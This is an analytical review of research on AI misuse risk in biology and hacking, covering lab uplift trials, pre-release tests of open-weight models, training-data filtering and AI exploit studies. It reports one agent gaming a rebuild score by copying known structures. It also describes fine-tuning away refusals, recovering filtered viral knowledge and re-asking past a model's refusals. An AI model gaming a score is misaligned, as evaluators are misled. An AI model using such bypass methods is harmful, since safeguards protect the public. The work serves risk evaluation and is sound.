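Researchers at SecureBio think that critics make too much of tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Pipetting takes days with supervision and weeks without. Running a whole protocol in the right order and recognizing common failures each take weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, and that large numbers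 of students learn those every year.

The trial supports the first part of this. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells in eight weeks without a teacher, a task many people had expected to depend on mentoring. The popularity of YouTube also fits, because a skill people can learn from free videos isn't much of a barrier. But most novices never completed the harder tasks, even though they were given all the equipment. The number of biology graduates is weak evidence about someone working alone, since students have instructors who correct their mistakes.

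Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, doubts that all knowledge called tacit is beyond the reach of a language model. He told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that people may need years of experience to connect many scattered pieces of information, whereas a model can hold them all at once. That would explain the high scores on written tests, but not why models helped so little in the laboratory.

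In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, offered an explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined the trial participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. The task began with a purely intellectual step, working out which of the supplied pieces of DNA were needed and how to join them. A model with enough context should be good at this.

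In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with access to models had requested materials, and 56 of those had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which implied a 21% success rate at the practical step. But many of them had also requested wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, so the success rate at the practical step may have been as high as 41%.

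The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials, but the reanalysis shows how many people this step may have held back. It is also consistent with the trial's results falling short of the forecasts, because the team had expected models to help most with the DNA task.

The reanalysis shows where people in the model group went wrong. To explain why they did no better than the control group, 18% of whom completed the task, we would need the same count for the control group. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the looser count. The 41% figure may also be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more capable at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues say it's impossible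 to know whether the others would have succeeded with a better plan.

Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed. The evidence therefore supports both explanations, and how much each contributed matters more than choosing between them. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the DNA task, or 32% instead of 16%. That is a substantial gain, but it assumes the most favorable success rate. Even then, about two thirds of the group would not have finished this task, which is only one of the three core tasks.

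### How long the result lasts

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle badly written prompts better. This weakens any argument that uses the 2025 result to show that current models are harmless. It doesn't show how much current models help, because the researchers tested the models' advice, not people following it. Better advice should remove one obstacle, which will make it clearer how much the practical work holds people back.

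After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected little change if Active Site repeated the trial. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would succeed in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions without the transcript analysis, and most of them had been badly wrong about the first trial.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models, though Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial. Reflection says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 that its laboratory trials are in their early stages, but its published experiment involved only written plans.

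The trial was becoming outdated while it ran. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that companies released four leading models during that time. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. The paper came out six months after the final session.

Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months and using cheaper tests in between. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organize them. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between his figures for two well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for the broader LAB-Bench. A trial with 320 people per group would probably cost less than the roughly $8 million implied by scaling costs in proportion to the number of participants, because Righetti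 says most of the expense is fixed.

He adds that his schedule works only if a company can reverse a release to some degree, for example by tightening safeguards after a trial finds a problem. A developer of an open-weight model would need the results before publishing the weights, or would have to infer them from trials of other models.

The delay matters less for open models in one way, because a trial of closed models can serve as a forecast for open ones, as Anthropic's planning trials do. The Active Site result may therefore be out of date for the leading closed models but still relevant to a weaker open one. The forecast would be incomplete, though, because people can fine-tune an open model on biology or connect it to specialized tools. For similar reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

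The largest gap in the laboratory evidence is that researchers have hardly tested experts on dangerous tasks or safe imitations of them. Most of the biosecurity specialists whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. Trained biologists gained from AI in Anthropic's planning trial. In the laboratory, they should be better than novices at spotting bad advice, but they also have less to learn. Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a study of ordinary science by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

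METR wants groups to start piloting trials with experts now, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. These trials would need fewer participants, because experts succeed more often. Detecting a rise in their success rate from 50% to 70% takes about 90 people per group, less than a third of the number needed to detect a doubling among Active Site's novices, but all of them would have to be trained biologists with weeks to spare.

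## Tests that developers run before releasing weights

A company that serves a closed model can test the version its customers will use, but one that publishes weights also has to consider versions that don't exist yet, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions about such a release: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to a dangerous level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

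The first question is whether a model is dangerous once its safeguards are removed. The MIT hackathon had already shown that someone could remove them, but it did not establish that the resulting model was dangerous. Testers still have to remove the safeguards, because refusals hide what information a model can provide. A model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero on a test, regardless of how many it could otherwise answer correctly.

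### OpenAI's worst-case gpt-oss

Before 2025, developers of open models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and their colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could. They assumed an attacker had strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

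The developers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then tried to maximize its ability in biology by training it on specialist questions and web searching. Separately, they tried to maximize its ability in hacking. They did not release the modified versions.

The closed model in the comparison was a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, the two scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned model was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it stayed below the expert baseline even after training aimed at that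 weakness. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High.

The three open models, all Chinese, were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally more capable than these, but mostly by small margins. It was clearly ahead on a new test built from protocols that experts had used and that were not online. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology without significantly advancing the frontier.

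Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and adding web browsing. One test consisted of long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned one scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Much of the knowledge was probably in the model before fine-tuning, so the difference between the two scores doesn't show that fine-tuning taught it to build weapons.

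The original model had never refused the hacking test questions, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 practice challenges barely improved the model, which still performed worse than o3. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, which would probably have improved too, so this comparison exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss and errs on the side of caution. But the most reassuring finding, that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss, comes from comparing the unmodified versions. Models with equal scores before fine-tuning may differ after it. A proper comparison would give every model the same fine-tuning, which the team says it didn't have the capacity to do.

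The first answer depends on OpenAI's threshold for High. OpenAI defines that threshold by how much a model helps novices, but no novices took part in the study. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in protocols, so a lot seemed to depend on that one score.

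METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. Of the six that METR considered urgent, five were about methods and reporting, and METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response. The sixth was to set clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally but did not reveal them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account.

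The review did not cover whether releasing the weights was wise. It also left out anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model for its own work and then published the result. This matters because different people often modify and republish an open model, and the last user needs only the skill to download the best version.

The study is still a much better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate, and its results support publishing gpt-oss when OpenAI did. A law that made publication depend on tests like these would need to set a public threshold. Otherwise each developer could decide what counts as a pass after seeing the scores.

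### Beam against Kimi K3

Reflection ran a trial with people before it released the weights of Beam, its first open model, in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 20 people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, the same virus as in the hackathon. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that was already available. The participants didn't know which model they had. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria, with some credit for getting further through the stages.

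The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the group's total of about 66. Without that user, the Kimi average falls to about 1.1, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 6.2 points to 0.7. The remaining gap depends on two people, a Kimi user who scored about 10 and a Beam user who scored about 4.

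Reflection reports that the difference was not statistically significant, and a gap that wide could easily arise by chance. If the two models were equally helpful and participants were assigned to them at random, the two highest scorers would land in the same group 9 times in 19, or 47% of the time, and the gap would then be at least as wide as the one Reflection found.

Reflection nevertheless sees evidence that Beam is slightly safer than Kimi, but that evidence comes almost entirely from one Kimi user. It also concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion would normally require a comparison group without a model, but everyone in the trial relied solely on an assigned model.

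Even without such a group, the low scores are some evidence that Beam doesn't help many people do well, because a model can't raise a success rate by more than the rate people achieve with it. But with only ten people per group, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the share of novices who could score 56 or more runs from zero to 31% with Beam, and from under 1% to about 45% with Kimi K3.

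The trial may also understate what people could do with Beam's weights. On a SecureBio test of refusals, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Reflection says only that the trial used a pre-launch checkpoint of Beam. If that checkpoint also refused dangerous questions, its lower scores are partly due to a safeguard that users can remove. Testing a version trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did, would have avoided this problem.

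Reflection's trial is as inconclusive as the Los Alamos pilot, so critics who rejected small studies with alarming results shouldn't accept this one because its result is reassuring. A developer about to release a model also has an interest in the answer. However, Reflection lists the small sample among the limitations and says the trial was only one part of its assessment. It also used an open model that people could already download as the comparison, which is relevant to a release decision.

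Leaving out the person who scored 56 shows that the average depends heavily on one score, but it would be a bad way to assess the danger, because a biological attack would take only a few unusually successful people. The trial can't show whether Kimi K3 caused that person's success. In a better trial, researchers would decide in advance what score counts as a useful plan and compare how many people in each group reach it. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 2% one would take about 135 people per group.

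### When the baseline rises

Reflection also gave 13 open models, including Beam, a set of biology tests. Beam scored highest on questions about dangerous human pathogens, with 61%, but the next four models were within about a point of it, and all 13 beat the expert reference score of 31%. On two DNA-design tasks, Beam came eleventh. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which in its framework means the model doesn't materially change the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

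Under that definition, a model can be more capable than any expert and still count as Limited if similar models are already public. In August 2025, OpenAI judged gpt-oss-120b against Kimi K2 and two other open models. Fifteen months later, Reflection included gpt-oss-120b in the baseline for judging Beam, and Beam will presumably be part of the baseline for later models.

Wallace and colleagues warned in their own study that such small steps can add up, so developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small steps can add up.

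Small trials make the problem worse. Suppose developers release five models in a row, and each helps novices 0.3 standard deviations more than the one before. A trial with ten people per group would detect any one of these steps only about one time in ten, so all five models would pass about 60% of the time. Novices using the fifth model would then do 1.5 standard deviations better than novices using the model that preceded all five. A trial of the same size comparing those two models directly would detect the difference almost nine times in ten.

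Developers could therefore catch gradual escalation by keeping one old model as a permanent reference, which is easy with open models because their weights remain available. The comparison would show how much open models had changed, though someone would still have to decide how much change is too much. OpenAI's approach rightly combined a comparison with other open models and a fixed limit, but outsiders can't see what that limit is.

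The best argument for a moving baseline is that Kimi K3 would still be available if Beam were kept private. This is correct for a single developer making a single decision, but the releases a government allows become the baseline for later ones. A government can limit how fast developers under its authority raise that baseline, but not how fast developers abroad do, which is partly why some proposals in 2026 were aimed at Chinese models.

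### Leaving viruses out of the training data

OpenAI partly followed the advice in Esvelt's classroom paper to keep dangerous material out of the training data. For gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous biological text and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. To see whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models scored about the same on biology.

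The cuts may have been too mild to matter, or they may have removed knowledge the tests don't measure, because most of the questions were about ordinary laboratory work. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence about filtering in general.

A clearer test exists for biological design models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences and can predict or generate new ones. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how biosecurity researchers first divided the risks. They expected chatbots to "raise the floor" by helping novices, and biological models to "raise the ceiling" for experts. None of the uplift trials with novices provides much evidence about biological models.

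The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences, excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. In October 2025, Wei, Che and colleagues tested whether this protection survives fine-tuning, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They trained the model further on some of the excluded viruses, then measured how well it could predict the sequences of related viruses it hadn't been trained on.

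The model's recovery depended on how closely the viruses held back were related to those used for training. When the team held back one species and trained on others in the same genus, the model learned to predict the missing species about as well as the harmless sequences in its original training data, using less than an hour of computing on one high-end chip. Recovery was much harder when the team held back a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family. In one family, the model improved by about 20% but remained worse than on harmless sequences, and in the other it did not improve significantly.

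A second test measured how well the model could rank the effects of mutations in human viruses. After about 29 hours of fine-tuning, the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered these viruses out of the training data. Wei and colleagues got nearly the same result without any fine-tuning by reading information from the model's internal calculations. Some of the information the filter was meant to remove could apparently be inferred from the remaining data.

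These results show that the filter is weak, not that Evo 2 is dangerous. A correlation of 0.164 explains less than 3% of the variation in how the mutations rank (0.164² ≈ 0.027). The model had matched an unfiltered one that was also poor at the task. Wei and colleagues say that Evo 2's abilities remain modest and not readily exploitable, and that filtering is still useful but not enough on its own. They note that filtering has sometimes been more robust in language models.

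A developer therefore can't show that open weights are safe just by saying what it left out of the training data. It has to test the model after someone has tried to put the knowledge back. The study also suggests that filtering out only the most dangerous species would achieve little if data on their close relatives are public. But it gives no strong reason to withhold Evo 2, because the unfiltered ESM 2 is already freely available and does about as well on the mutation task.

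### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Some developers of biological tools publish a paper but keep the code and weights private, either to make money or to prevent misuse. Withholding them works only if other people can't easily rebuild the tool. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, October 2026), a joint project of the UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents, which are language models that write and run software with little supervision, could rebuild such tools.

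The agents had to rebuild selected functions of three tools. One was a closed-source molecule-design program that the researchers don't name. The others were ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates protein structures. The agents had 12 hours on one graphics chip and no internet access. They received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure.

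With the whole paper, the average scores over three attempts were:

| Agent | Closed molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (not a real rebuild) |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open) | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol got its high score on RFdiffusion3 by copying known protein structures instead of training a tool to generate new ones. Opus 5 twice reached about 60% of the original tool's score, but almost all of its structures lacked a common feature of natural proteins. The researchers counted no attempt as a clear success. The time limit may partly explain this, because the original tool's published training code scored zero after 12 hours.

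Rebuilding the simpler tools cost an average of $13 to $19 per attempt. Withholding details of the method made little difference. For ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the paper. Some agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN from training, since an automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with three of 24 for the closed molecule tool.

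The scores measure less than the word "rebuild" suggests. The molecule tool was scored mainly on whether it produced chemically valid molecules, which is necessary for a useful tool but not sufficient. Scores above 100% show only that an agent optimized for that measure more than the original developers had. Muthupandiyan and colleagues claim to have reproduced only selected functions of the tools, and they consider three tools too few for general conclusions.

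AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that rebuilding could undermine attempts to control access to tools with harmful uses. The results support that concern for simple tools, where withholding the weights but publishing the method may delay a capable user by only a day. For a tool as complex as RFdiffusion3, withholding the weights still seems to offer some protection, though nobody knows how long that will last.

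Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest looking more closely at controls on data. This is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test such controls, because every agent received suitable training data. Comparing agents given the data with agents denied it would show how much the controls could achieve. Data controls would do little about tools that learn from data already in public archives.

The study is also relevant to restricting coding agents. The open-weight model Kimi K3 rebuilt the two simpler tools about as well as the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol did, and nobody can now withdraw Kimi K3's weights. Claude Fable 5, also closed, refused the task, which shows that a company can block this kind of work. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it, so in October 2026 someone who wanted to rebuild one of these tools didn't need an open-weight model.

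## Studies of AI-assisted hacking

Researchers can test hacking more directly than biology. They can copy real software onto an isolated machine, let a model attack it and see whether the attack works, so they don't have to guess whether a written plan would succeed. Most of these studies involve no human participants, but they still need a baseline.

### From a flaw to an attack

A hacker first has to find a vulnerability (a flaw in a program) and then write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a penetration tester (someone paid to probe systems for weaknesses), compares the first step to noticing a weakness in a padlock and the second to making a pick that opens it. The hacker then has to find a target that runs the flawed program, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. A model can be good at one step and poor at the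 next.

Even without AI, attackers can scan for known flaws with free tools and download exploits that other people have posted online. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), the security firm VulnCheck reports collecting more than 20,000 public exploits and analyses in 2025. Some of what people post is useless, and fake exploits written by AI have become common. Still, a study that gives a model internet access has to show that the model did more than find and run someone else's code.

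Defenders are also part of the baseline, because they can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first. Tests of what a model can attack don't measure which side it helps more. A model that doubles the number of flaws people find might help either attackers or defenders more, depending on who finds the flaws first and how fast users install the fixes.

### Fifteen known flaws

In early 2024 a group at the University of Illinois published two papers on hacking by AI agents. The first was about simplified websites. For the second, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly known flaws in real open-source software. A "one-day" vulnerability is publicly known but not yet fixed on some users' systems. The agent could browse websites, search the web, and write and run code.

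GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given the public description of each and five attempts at it. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Only 40% of GPT-4's individual attempts succeeded, which matters because a failed attempt on a real system might alert someone. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified five of the flaws but exploited only one of the 15 (7%). The paper is therefore mostly about writing exploits for known flaws and offers little evidence that GPT-4 can find and exploit new ones.

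A success rate of 13 out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98%. That range applies only to flaws similar to the ones tested, and Fang and colleagues excluded those they couldn't reproduce, which may have favored simple ones.

Two free scanners also scored zero, but this is a weak baseline. Fang and colleagues couldn't run them on some of the flaws, and they acknowledge that the scanners can't exploit flaws on their own. The cost comparison with people is weaker still, because no human expert attempted the tasks. The team calculated that GPT-4 cost $8.80 per successful exploit and that a human expert would cost $25, but it assumed the expert would need half an hour at $50 an hour.

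The security researcher Chris Rohlf criticized the group's first paper in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024). *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024), his response to the second, focuses on the agent's web search. He found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws, mostly a few lines long and linked from each flaw's entry in the official US database. In his view, the results showed that GPT-4 could fetch and combine existing code, which is useful automation but not a new ability to hack.

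Critics made the same objection to the MIT exercises, which had no search-only group. If 11 of the 15 flaws had public exploits, the objection applies to at least nine of GPT-4's 13 successes. A better experiment would have run the agent with and without web search, or compared it with a simple program that downloads whatever exploit the database links to.

However, Rohlf only inferred from the study's design that the agent had copied the exploits, because Fang and colleagues had published neither their code nor the agent's output. They withheld the prompts at OpenAI's request but offered to share them with people who asked. Rohlf also gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. That result supports his explanation, but the test covered only one flaw.

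The open models had the same search tool and still scored zero, which is also evidence that public exploits weren't enough. Fang and colleagues thought these models were much worse than GPT-4 at using tools. GPT-4 therefore added something over the other models, even if it was only skill in following published instructions. That skill might be quite valuable to an attacker who needs the same instructions carried out on thousands of machines.

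Rohlf overstated the opposite case when he wrote that models help defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers. He gave no measurements for either side. Gregory (2024) interviewed another skeptic, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, who saw language models as a co-pilot for hackers and wondered whether the agent had worked without human help.

Fang and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Rohlf. In the abstract of a later paper, which Schneier quotes in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, the group acknowledges that earlier agents did poorly on flaws nobody had described to them and reports that teams of agents can exploit such flaws. This addresses how much the agent is told, but it doesn't show what the first agent took from the web.

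The 2024 result was, if anything, reassuring about open-weight models, since none of them exploited a single flaw. Consistent with this, Kapoor and colleagues judged that year that the marginal cyber risk of open models was low. Both findings provide little evidence about models released two years later.

Anthropic ran a more demanding version of the test in 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built eight working exploits without human help. A patch shows what a company changed but doesn't explain how to carry out an attack. Anthropic says that scarce expertise used to limit exploit writing more than any other part of such attacks, and that this limit has largely disappeared. It also notes that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

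### Mythos and the spending surge

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited access so that defenders could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Skeptics called this marketing. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about finding flaws than about exploiting them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Skeptics who had found the two models roughly equal had relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos or on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum.

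The gap is clearest on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Mythos ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, on 16 to 18 of them, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a clear advance and reports that the model improved most on simulated attacks with many steps.

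The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so companies were also searching much harder than before. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending, but the evidence doesn't include a comparison with an older model given an equal budget.

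Results from individual projects differ. Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox fixed in April, but only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in curl, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than those tools. However, a tool used after others has fewer easy flaws left to find, and curl is one of the most heavily checked programs. Neither case compares models under the same conditions.

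Claude Mythos seems to raise relatively few false alarms, which saves people a lot of work. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that it flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms checked 1,900 of them, and 90.8% were real. The other 21,119 had received no outside review by late May, and the true rate among them may be lower if the reviewers started with the most promising ones. Maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 reports, but only 97 fixes had gone into the software. Until a flaw is fixed, anyone with a comparable model could find and exploit it.

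### Can a small open model find the same flaws?

Days after the Mythos announcement, the security company AISLE reported that small open models could do much of the same work as Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight inexpensive models the section of code containing a flaw that Mythos had found in FreeBSD, an operating system. All eight found it. One was gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Another open model, Qwen3 32B, called that code robust.

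This was much easier than what Mythos did, because someone had already found and isolated the right code. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt even specified which feature of the code to consider. Fort acknowledges the first limitation, saying the experiments don't show open models finding and exploiting flaws from start to finish. He argues that a cheap model is good enough once a well-designed system has narrowed down the code. The penetration tester found in their review that people often cited the result as proof of much more than this.

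A model that flags all code as vulnerable will find every real flaw, so researchers also need to count its false alarms. AISLE's original experiment included one short piece of safe code that looked vulnerable, but not the fixed versions of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD code. After a reader found that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the fixed FreeBSD code, AISLE ran six models three times each on the faulty and fixed versions. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version and in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed one. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time, and it had raised a false alarm on the safe code in the original experiment.

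False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which ten contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags two thirds of the sound functions will produce about 6,660 false alarms, so only one alert in 667 will be real. The two-thirds rate comes from code that closely resembles a real flaw, so the rate for ordinary code is probably lower. Even at 5%, there would be about 500 false alarms, and only about 2% of alerts would be real. An attacker needs only one real flaw and can test the alerts to rule out false ones, but testing them takes skill at writing exploits, where Mythos had its clearest lead.

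Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the same two flaws with less help. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave five models the whole file and asked each eight times to find the vulnerability. It counted no answer as fully correct, though in two runs GPT-5.4 named the right part of the FreeBSD code and explained some of the problem. The models did much better when they saw only the faulty function. On FreeBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep classes as open, did so in six. Semgrep writes that DeepSeek R1 failed all eight, but its table shows that the model named the right function in four.

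Semgrep's results support the objection that AISLE pointed the models at the answer. They don't show that open models are worse than closed ones at finding flaws, since the closed models also failed on whole files. Semgrep didn't run Mythos, which had been able to explore a program and test its ideas over many attempts. Semgrep gave the other models a simple prompt instead, so its results may underestimate what they could do.

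According to the penetration tester's review, AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models after software had narrowed the search, but it did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD one. A fair test would give Mythos and an open model the same whole program, tools and budget, and would count false alarms. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* comes closer to this for one class of flaw. An open-weight model costing $4.29 per run found a larger share of the real flaws than Mythos did, and a larger share of its alerts were real. However, Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method, and Mythos was also searching for many other kinds of flaw.

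Both companies have a commercial interest in their findings. AISLE sells a system built around models from several developers, so it benefits if the system matters more than the model. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who advises AISLE, cited its result when he dismissed Mythos as hype. Semgrep found that models work best after conventional software has selected the code to check, which is also good for its business. These interests don't make the experiments wrong, and AISLE published its transcripts, unlike the Illinois group.

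The dispute over AISLE's result is also awkward for people who use the result to defend open models. If small open models can find the same flaws as Mythos, the next open release adds little risk at that step, but only because existing open models already pose that risk. If they can't, keeping the strongest models closed may still give defenders time.

### How far open models trail

Government institutes have tried to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and estimated a gap of four to seven months. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months.

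AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

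The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though more attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

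The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed on GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) also rated its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. A few days later the two institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, shortly before its weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
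|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | not given as a single figure |
| Exploits that could run any code, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The difference in exploits is too large to be due to chance. Even allowing for the small number of tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate on flaws like these is probably below 9%, compared with about half for the leading models. The difference in complete network attacks is less certain because each model had only ten attempts. But even one success shows that an open model can take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once it has access. The simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left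 open. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but had no confirmed successes on the hardest set of tasks.

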